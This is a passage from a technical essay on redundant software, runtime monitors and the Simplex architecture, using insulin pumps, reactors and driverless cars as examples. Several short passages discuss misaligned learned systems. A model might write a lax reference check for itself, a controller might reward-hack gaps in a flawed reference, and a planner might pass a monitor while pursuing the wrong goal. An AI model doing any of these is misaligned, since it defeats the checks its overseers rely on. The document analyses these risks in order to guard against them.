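Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while the programs in one of Kelly's experiments had failed on 27%. They conceded that Kelly might have chosen harder inputs. Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. Another study had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures.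 This is plausible, since a tester may overlook the same case as the programmer.

Joseph also argued that the experiment counted failures wrongly. If two of three programs fail but give different wrong outputs, there is no wrong majority, and the voting program can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. That seems right for a voting system that keeps an aircraft flying. But Joseph's point matters more for a reference meant to raise an alarm, because a controller that gives 3 units too many and a rule that gives 2 too few will disagree even though both are wrong. In allow-or-deny decisions, two programs that are both wrong will always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

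The critics also claimed that a more disciplined process had produced different results. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the published work. They also argued that the 64-page Los Angeles specification had fixed so much of the design that the versions hardly differed. A separate NASA-led project, with Kelly on the team, had run 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

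Lyu later produced better evidence for the critics' side. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, had 34 student teams in Hong Kong write the NASA project's program, which calculates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors. The teams worked from a corrected specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. On 100,000 further random inputs, 30 of the 34 programs never failed. The other four produced 57 joint failures in total, close to the figure of about 63 that chance would predict, which comes from multiplying their failure rates.

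The pairs that make up that total varied. One pair failed together 25 times when 8 would be expected by chance, and another never did when 17 would be expected. With only four failing programs, the result could easily have been different, but it suggests that a good specification and thorough testing leave fewer shared failures.

### Whether voting helps anyway

Knight and Leveson's data show that voting helped, and they never concluded that it was useless. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average set of three, taking the majority, failed on 40. The published failure rates imply that the average set would have failed on about one if the programs had failed independently. So voting cut failures by a factor of about 17, when an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

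Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued from such evidence that several versions are more reliable than one good version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. He argued this even though he had seen the outputs of nine seismic packages diverge. But the alternative to three ordinary programs is one program with three times the budget, and averages over student programs don't show which is better. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha considered this choice in 2001 and almost always preferred to spend the whole budget on one reliable version.

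Individual sets of programs also vary widely around the averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some sets of three programs in the Knight and Leveson data were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A company builds only one set and may not know whether it is a good one.

Checking against a reference requires less of the second program than voting does, because a person can investigate any disagreement. Bishop describes an experiment in which three programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor ran on the same inputs, and any discrepancy led to an analysis of all three. These analyses found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as found only if the majority outvoted the faulty program, and the comparisons found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. The programs differed, so the figures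 aren't strictly comparable. Still, voting has a clear disadvantage, because nobody looks for the fault if two faulty programs outvote a correct one.

### A model of easy and hard inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why programs can fail together even if the programmers work entirely separately. They imagined all the programmers who might write a given program. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that would fail on it. An easy input has θ near zero, and a tricky input that half of the programs would fail on has θ = 0.5.

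Pick two programs at random from this population. On a particular input, each fails with probability θ(x), and since the choices are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ² over all inputs. If *p* is the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical program, then by the definition of variance

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

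The *p*² term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. So two programs chosen this way fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest have θ = 0. A typical program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. But both can fail only on the hard 10%, where they do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the joint failure rate is 0.1%, ten times the independent figure. The formula gives the same result, since *p*² = 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0009, which add up to 0.001.

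If one program fails on an input, the input must be a hard one, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing on it, rather than 1%. If one program is the learned system and the other its reference, the reference would be wrong on 10% of the inputs where the learned system is wrong. When outputs are yes-or-no, the two wrong answers would match, so the comparison would miss all of those errors.

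Majority voting makes failure more likely on very hard inputs. If 70% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails 78% of the time, and adding more versions brings the failure rate closer to 100%.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs from different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and its own average failure rate. On a given input both programs fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging this over all inputs gives

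$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike the variance, it can also be negative. This happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the trained controller fails on a tenth of the inputs in some hard region that makes up 10% of the total, and the dosing rule does the same in a hard region of its own. Each fails on 1% of all inputs. Their joint failures then depend entirely on how much the regions overlap:

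| Inputs hard for both (% of all inputs) | Joint failures (% of all inputs) | Controller's failures on which the rule also fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

The 1% row shows the result if the programs failed independently, and only the row above it has a negative covariance. At 10% overlap, exactly the same inputs are hard for both methods, which reproduces Eckhardt and Lee's result.

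Bishop reports a case of strongly negative dependence between faults in real programs. In early versions of the reactor programs, some faults in one program only produced a 1 where the right output was 0, and matching faults in another only produced a 0 where the right output was 1, so they could never coincide. Other pairs of faults in the same programs coincided far more often than chance would predict.

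Nobody can calculate θ for a new project, because that would require many separately written programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers can't assume that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 will make a system that fails once in a million, so they have to measure the pair they have.

### Programs that AI wrote

Writing many versions used to be the main expense, but AI has made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. They gave the original specification to 23 models across five agent systems and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test.

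On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much larger share than among the students' programs. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they had failed independently. Both programs failed at least once in 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, the two failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121 they came from different agent systems. Using different programming languages did not help much either.

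Most of the failures came from a mistake about circles. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. For two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly calculate that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

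A subtler error concerned which side of an angle to measure. A bend of 170 degrees on one side is 190 degrees on the other, and the specification left unclear which to use. The supplied comparison function treated two numbers as equal if they differed by a small enough fraction, so it allowed a slightly wider gap around 190 than around 170. Programs that measured the larger angle therefore gave different answers in borderline cases, much as the students' programs that compared cosines had.

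Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The angle error fits an ambiguous part. The circle question seems clear enough, but the agents used the wrong geometry, as some of the students had.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 across all 17,296 possible sets of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of about 18,600 failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 each. In the worst sets, the majority failed on 419 inputs.

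Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five gave 44%. The share of cases in which every test passed rose only from 88% to 91%.

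Using different models mattered most. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved only 27% of the gain expected if the versions failed independently with three versions, and 24% with five. Asking for unconventional solutions in the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models passed every test in 97% of cases, but the stronger model alone did so in 98%.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had taken the same wrong shortcut, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They used totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. The stronger models shared fewer failures with the others, and the study left out the largest models, partly because of their cost, so newer models may do better. But contest problems have unusually clear specifications, so the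 shared failures could be worse in ordinary software.

### A trained controller and a hand-written rule

All of these experiments compared human-written programs with other human-written programs, or AI-written programs with other AI-written programs. None of them paired a neural network with a hand-written program, so they don't show how large the covariance is for such a pair. The Virginia researchers did run a network and a hand-written algorithm on the same inputs, but they measured the difference between the two insulin rates, not how often both were wrong.

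We have reason to expect a network and a rule to fail on different inputs. In the earlier examples, the controller failed on a glucose reading that was rare in its training data, the rule failed after a run, and each program handled the case the other got wrong. This is the best argument for expecting them to fail together less often than the 27 Pascal programs did.

But some inputs, such as a meal entered with the wrong amount of carbohydrate, are hard for any method. The covariance depends on how many of the controller's errors come from such inputs and how many from its own peculiarities.

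Engineers could estimate how often the controller and the rule are both wrong by using a simulator that calculates the right dose for each virtual lunch. Suppose that in 10,000 lunches the controller's dose is wrong 200 times and the rule's 300 times. If the errors were independent, both doses would be expected to be wrong on 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6 lunches. If the engineers count 45, joint failures are 7.5 times as common as expected, and the rule is wrong on 22.5% of the controller's errors. They should then check in how many of the 45 both doses are wrong in the same direction and within the tolerance of each other, because the comparison would miss those errors.

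This estimate would probably be too low, because a simulator contains only the difficulties its authors thought of, and they may not have included wearers who misjudge their meals. Joint failures on real patients are harder to count, since nobody knows the right dose.

### What the two programs may still share

Without a measurement, engineers can still look for things that would make both programs fail together, and the specification is an obvious place to start. In a German reactor experiment that Bishop describes, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the errors in the specification they shared. When experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote the reactor programs mentioned earlier, every fault that the comparison found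 came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.

A learned system has no specification in this sense, but the people who choose its reward often write the hand-written rule too, with the same idea of the job. Suppose they forget that wearers who become pregnant need tighter glucose control. The reward and the rule then both aim for the ordinary target, and the two programs agree at every meal. Both have the same wrong objective, so their disagreement rate would not reveal the error.

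Asking a separate team to write the rule would help, but it could make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way of catching such mistakes.

Both programs may also depend on the same sensor. If it reads 180 mg/dL when glucose is 120, the dosing rule adds 3 units that the wearer doesn't need, and a controller that relies on the reading will do much the same. Nuclear plants reduce this risk by giving each protection channel its own inputs. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe channels that separately read and process plant data. Any one channel can shut the reactor down. Separate sensors cause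 more false alarms, however, since two healthy sensors seldom give exactly the same reading. Shared readings are therefore still better for finding faults in the controller, but a second sensor would be better for a live check on the whole device.

The two systems' errors overlap most when the reference produced the learned system's training data. Wherever the Virginia researchers' algorithm gave a wrong dose, the network's training data presented that dose as correct. If the algorithm is wrong on 1% of inputs and the network copies it perfectly, both are wrong on the same 1%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Comparing their doses therefore shows how well the network copied the algorithm, but gives almost no evidence about whether the doses are right. The same problem arises in a weaker form when the reward and the reference share a glucose model.

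Finally, AI may have written the reference. It still counts as one because it has no trained parameters, but its mistakes come from a language model. If the learned system is another program from the same model, or the model itself, both may contain the same misconceptions, since language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. The results from Nogueira and colleagues suggest using a different model to write the reference, though this would remove only some of the shared errors.

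These experiments all studied honest mistakes. None tested the risk that a model pursuing something other than what its designers intended might write a reference that permits its own behaviour. Engineers could guard against this by having someone who understands diabetes read the code. This takes a few minutes for a rule that fits on one line, and the rule may well have no faults. Checking a reference as long as a seismic package would be much harder.

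## A simple verified program that can take over from the learned one

When engineers expect both programs to contain faults, they need to know how often the two fail together, which is hard to measure. That rate matters much less if the reference is so simple that it may have no faults. Engineers also have good reasons to trust such a reference, so they can let it take over from the learned one.

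### A reference that may be perfect

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how reliable such a pair is.

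They call the backup "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. It may still depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways.

Let *p* be the probability that the learned system fails on a random input, and *q* the probability that the reference is imperfect. Both can fail on the same input only if the learned system fails and the reference is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst assumption about an imperfect reference, which is that it fails on every input where the other program fails. But whether the reference has a fault was settled when someone built it, so if we know *p*, the fault tells us nothing more about whether the learned system will fail on the next input. We can therefore multiply:

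$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p\,q$$

If the learned system fails once in 1,000 inputs and the reference has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on the same input is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. Unlike Littlewood and Miller's model, this bound has no covariance term. Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind, but their derivation doesn't depend on how the first program works, so it should also hold for a neural network.

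A reference that fails on 1% of inputs is much less useful than one with a 1% chance of being imperfect. If the learned system fails on one input in 1,000, all of those inputs might be among the 1% on which the reference also fails, in which case the reference would add nothing.

The 10⁻⁵ is also an average over references that engineers might have built. About 99 out of 100 such references would be perfect, so they would never fail at the same time as the learned system. The other one could fail together with the learned system on as many as one in 1,000 inputs, and a company that builds one device doesn't know which kind of reference it has.

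### Estimating the two probabilities

Engineers can estimate *p* by testing. About 3,000 random tests in a row without a failure give 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby think that testing can support values down to about 1 in 10,000 if the tests resemble real use and someone can tell which outputs are wrong. Both conditions are difficult to meet for a learned insulin controller, because drift can make last year's tests unrepresentative and nobody knows the right dose to compare its outputs with.

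Ordinary testing cannot give *q* directly, because *q* is a judgement about whether any fault exists. The best evidence is a very simple design, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and a careful check that the specification captures what safety requires. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If the final tests reveal even one failure, the reference can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and engineers have to replace it.

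Multiplying the two estimates has a further problem. The product is a valid limit if the true probabilities are known, but an assessor's beliefs about them are not independent. For example, if engineers see the learned controller fail in testing and start to wonder whether they misunderstood the requirements, they should also have less confidence in the reference. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

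Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for causes that would defeat both programs, such as a shared sensor or a wrong idea of what is safe. They set *C* at 10⁻⁵, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. As the programs improve, *C* soon makes up most of the total. If *p* and *q* both improve to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still just over 10⁻⁵.

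Another method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that *p* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *q* is too, they can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million inputs. This works even if their beliefs about *p* and *q* are related, but a 15% doubt is large for a safety-critical device.

Learned systems may add a source of dependence that the Sizewell engineers didn't face. Suppose developers train a controller with the reference running and penalise it whenever the reference intervenes. If the reference misses some failures, training may push the controller toward them, a form of reward hacking (scoring well while doing worse at the intended task). The controller would then tend to fail more often if the reference is flawed, so multiplying separate estimates of the two would give too optimistic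 an answer. Training the controller without the reference would remove this source of dependence.

### The Simplex architecture

A reactor's backup can shut the reactor down, which is always possible and usually safe, but an aircraft or an insulin pump has to keep working. The Simplex architecture handles this with a simple controller that can take over and a monitor that triggers the switch. Lui Sha, who preferred one reliable program to several that vote, described it in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums up its aim as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

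*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later paper by Sha, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but stop it from adding, deleting or changing any item. They then check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

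Checking a command to an aircraft or a pump is harder, because the correct command may not be known. Sha's solution is to accept a command, even if it isn't the best one, as long as the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. The states from which the simple controller can do this make up the recoverable set.

An insulin pump shows why the set matters. Suppose the simple controller can only stop the pump. A wearer has a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and 2 units of insulin still active, and has not eaten. If each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, the active insulin will bring it to 160, and an extra dose of *d* units would bring it to 160 − 20*d*. To keep glucose at 70 or above, the dose can be at most 4.5 units. If the learned controller outputs a dose of 5, the monitor has to block it immediately. Waiting until glucose reaches 70 would be too late, because stopping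 the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body.

The ordinary dosing rule, with a target of 120, would give this wearer (200 − 120)/20 − 2 = 2 units. A comparison with a half-unit tolerance would raise an alarm for any dose below 1.5 or above 2.5 units. The Simplex monitor accepts any dose from zero to 4.5 units, because it checks only whether the dose is safe, not whether the two controllers agree. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't need to be functionally equivalent. That makes the simple one much easier to write and verify, since all it has to do is stop the pump.

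It also means that the monitor misses any harm left out of its definition of safety. A controller that gave no insulin, perhaps because its developers had rewarded it for saving money, would pass this check at every meal for weeks. Engineers could add an upper limit on glucose, but the simple controller would then have to give insulin as well as stop it, and would be harder to verify.

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws. Those laws had been in use for over 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

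### When to switch, and when to switch back

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) give the full switching rule in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*:

$$\text{controller in charge} = \begin{cases} \text{learned} & \text{if } x' \in R \text{ and } t \ge t_s + T \\ \text{simple} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x′* is the state the monitor predicts for the next step if the system follows the learned controller's command, and *R* is the recoverable set. The last switch to the simple controller happened at time *t*<sub>s</sub>, and *T* is the minimum time the simple controller must then stay in charge. Without this minimum, control could switch back and forth so quickly that the system became unstable, even if each controller were stable alone.

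In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used distance instead of time to prevent this. A small neural network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a classical controller as backup. Every two milliseconds, the monitor turns the angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. The classical controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the number falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the classical controller recovered it.

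Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step because their hardware left little time to run it. Without it, one bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. They never saw this happen, probably because their estimate of the recoverable set was much smaller than the real one.

Finding the recoverable set is usually the hardest part. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), calculating every state the system could reach takes a lot of computation at runtime. Engineers can work out simpler switching conditions in advance, but some of these cover only the next control step. Making the set too large is dangerous, but making it too small keeps the learned controller out of use.

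Jäger and colleagues show the drawbacks this can have for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path on a 2-metre-wide pavement. Their simple controller steers towards a point 1 metre ahead at no more than half a metre per second. To find its recoverable set, they ran nearly 1.2 million simulations from different starting positions. In these simulations, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path once the controller took over inside that set. They then tested two neural controllers, one of which they had deliberately stopped training early. The table gives results from 30 simulated runs of each controller on a track with sharp corners.

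| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept both networks within the 1-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But the robot was hardly faster than with the simple controller alone and strayed further from the path, so there was little reason to use a network on this track. Simplex did slightly better on a gently curving track, where the robot averaged 0.543 metres per second with Simplex and the fully trained network, compared with 0.498 with the simple controller alone. The speeds were low partly because the simple controller had to keep control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch.

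The 0.936 figure is also well above the 0.681 that the analysis predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute the gap to the sharp corners, which their simulations had not covered. The robot stayed within the limit, but the recoverable set they had calculated did not guarantee that it would.

### A laser check on a neural obstacle detector

A driverless car can't use Simplex to avoid obstacles if the monitor relies on a neural network to detect them. The network might miss a parked van, and the monitor would then let the car hit it. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by a group that includes Sha, gives the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points, and a classical algorithm groups nearby points into objects. The algorithm doesn't identify the objects, because the car should avoid a fallen tree just as it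 should avoid a van.

Because the algorithm uses only geometry, engineers can work out which obstacles it is certain to find. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) give the condition in *Synergistic Simplex*:

$$y \ge kx + b$$

Here *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Laser beams spread apart as they travel, so a distant object has to be taller for enough of them to hit it.

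This condition also sets a speed limit. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The detector is then guaranteed to find a half-metre-high obstacle only within 30 metres, because 0.01 × 30 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it can stop within 30 metres at speeds up to about 58 km/h. Above that speed, the guarantee no longer covers obstacles of this height.

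When the neural system misses an obstacle that the laser detector finds, Perception Simplex stops the car. It also stops for obstacles beside the lane, because it doesn't know where the lane is. Bansal and colleagues designed Synergistic Simplex to reduce these needless stops by letting the two sides exchange information. It chooses an action as follows:

1. The neural system proposes an action, and the car carries it out if the safety program can verify that it is safe.
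2. If not, the safety program sends the neural system the constraint it broke, such as the position of an obstacle, and asks for a new action.
3. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety program brakes.

The safety proof is short. Every action the car takes either has passed the check or is the verified braking action. The proof depends on the check never approving an unsafe action and on braking always being able to keep the car safe.

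The safety program also takes information from the neural system, which is more controversial. It uses the neural system's estimate of the lane's position so that it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers only cases where obstacle detection fails and everything else works. They allow the safety program to use lane detection because lane detection neither feeds into the neural obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prohibit it from using anything that feeds into that detector, since one error could then mislead both the detector and the safety program.

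The paper's own analysis shows that the new design is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error has a 10% chance of causing an accident directly and a 50% chance of misleading the safety program, while a missed obstacle has a 90% chance of causing an accident if nothing intervenes. If both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 91% without a safety program, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with the new design. For example, the neural system might miss a van and also place the lane a metre too far to the left, so that the safety program places the van in the next lane. Both outputs come from the same driving model and the same sensors, so heavy rain could easily cause both errors. The proof calls the outputs independent because neither feeds into the other, but that doesn't make their errors statistically independent.

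Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the neural system driving on an empty road and replayed its actions with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the neural system alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped the car without a collision.

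The designs differed when the obstacle was just outside the lane. No car hit it, but Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs because it stopped the car in the other nine. Synergistic Simplex completed seven, and the neural system alone completed all ten. The two Simplex designs took about 15 seconds when they finished, compared with 10.5 for the neural system. In a different simulator, the planner could respond to constraints. Sending it the obstacle's position let the car finish 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

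These results are encouraging but cover a narrow case. The guarantee assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road. Bansal and colleagues tested each direction of communication separately, but never both in one car. The simulated road was also empty apart from the obstacle, so the tests didn't show how dangerous an unnecessary stop can be with another car close behind.

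### A monitor with the wrong rule

A monitor that works exactly as specified can still cause harm if its rule is a poor guide to danger. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. Its monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

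Engineers who try to avoid false alarms can end up suppressing real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks had plenty. A separate device was checking for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers seemed healthy and was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept the commands from reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones.

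They also calculate false alarms separately from missed failures, because a monitor may be perfect at avoiding one but not the other. If a needless takeover would have very serious consequences, they suggest that the chance of the monitor having a fault that causes one may have to be as low as one in a million. If the monitor does well in testing, a chance of about one in 1,000 could be acceptable.

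Even a well-chosen safety rule covers only part of what people want from a machine. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They injected faults into the planner that could make the car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area without driving dangerously.

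With no monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. The completion rate stayed at 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and other local dangers. This monitor occasionally took over because of traffic, but it detected none of the mission faults, and the car entered restricted areas as often as before. Tsai and Hariri then used a monitor that also included the mission's rules and predicted several steps ahead whether the car could still complete the mission, and the completion rate rose to 73%.

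The Simplex monitor was almost certain to fail, since it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The improvement from the mission monitor is more informative, although the planner in the main test was rule-based rather than learned. In a smaller test where a neural network chose the commands, the car completed 28% of 36 missions without a monitor, 25% with the Simplex monitor and 75% with the mission monitor.

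In runs without injected faults, the mission monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. In all 30 missions that failed with the monitor running, the backup controller had taken over but could not prevent the failure. That controller only slowed the car and kept it in its lane, so it couldn't plan a new route to a checkpoint.

A misaligned learned planner could produce commands much like these injected faults and drive carefully to the wrong place. A monitor can stop it if someone has written down the rule it breaks. Tsai and Hariri could write their rules in a few lines because checkpoints have locations and a fuel budget is a number. A rule against a car always choosing routes past its manufacturer's charging stations would be harder to write.

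### Nvidia's two driving systems

Nvidia uses a related design in driving software it supplies to carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz. An end-to-end model, trained to turn sensor data into a driving path, runs beside a classical driving system. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that a separate evaluator lets the end-to-end model drive when confidence is high that it can do so safely. Otherwise, the classical system takes over.

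This differs from the basic Simplex design in two ways that matter for safety. First, it relies on the model's confidence rather than on a check that the car is in a recoverable state, and a model can be confident and wrong. Second, the classical system has to drive the car, not just stop it, so it needs far more code than the laser detector, which makes it much harder to argue that the system may be perfect. Classical driving systems also commonly use neural networks to recognise objects, so parts of the reference may themselves be learned.

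Nvidia's public descriptions explain the arrangement but don't include measurements of what it adds. To judge its value, outsiders would need to know how often the classical system takes over and how many of those takeovers are unnecessary. They would also need crash rates for the end-to-end model with and without its backup, at least in simulation.

### What safety standards require

Safety standards generally favour having the strongest evidence for the simplest part. Aviation software is assigned levels, with Level A for the most critical. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a function needing Level A can consist of a Level C program and a Level A monitor. Sha describes a similar design in which a Level C guidance system, too complex to certify any higher, sends commands to a Level A autopilot.

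The rules on learned components are less settled. Bansal and colleagues interpret ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and DO-178C, its counterpart for aircraft software, as prohibiting a safety program from using unverifiable neural outputs. That would rule out the lane information in their own design unless regulators accepted their proof. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that a monitor could in theory contain AI, but calls leaving it out "a reasonable design choice" because engineers need more confidence in the monitor than in the component it watches. It also recommends checking whether the monitor and the component depend on the same input data.

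According to *GURU* (2026), more recent guidance puts learned components through a development process with independent verification. The paper lists documents from European and American aviation regulators and a joint industry standard still in development. Independent verification can take place entirely before release, so it doesn't necessarily require a hand-written program to supervise the learned one in use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closer to that in its 2024 assessment, where it expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles.

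## Running one system in shadow mode

In shadow mode, one of the two programs affects what happens, and engineers only record the outputs of the other, the shadow. Before launch, the shadow is usually the learned system. After launch, it can be the hand-written reference instead.

### Before launch and after it

Suppose the dosing rule controls an insulin pump and the learned controller is the shadow. The log needs to include the inputs, both doses, how long each program took, any crash or missing output, and the wearer's glucose over the next few hours. Engineers review a case if the doses differ by more than the tolerance or the controller fails to produce a dose in time. They should also review cases where the programs agreed but glucose still left the safe range. Then they fix the controller and start again, collect more data, or let the controller run the pump, probably for a few wearers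 first. For hospitals, *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* leaves the decision to put a model into use to the clinical team, which judges the model's performance and usefulness.

After launch, the controller sets the dose and the rule becomes the shadow. The log looks much the same, but the glucose readings now follow from the controller's doses, so engineers get direct evidence of how well those doses work and no longer get it for the rule's. A single large gap between the two doses needs attention within minutes, because the wearer is about to receive the controller's dose. A slow rise in the disagreement rate, which a running sum can detect, leaves more time. Depending on the cause, engineers might update the rule's settings, retrain the controller or, if they haven't retired the rule, give control back to it.

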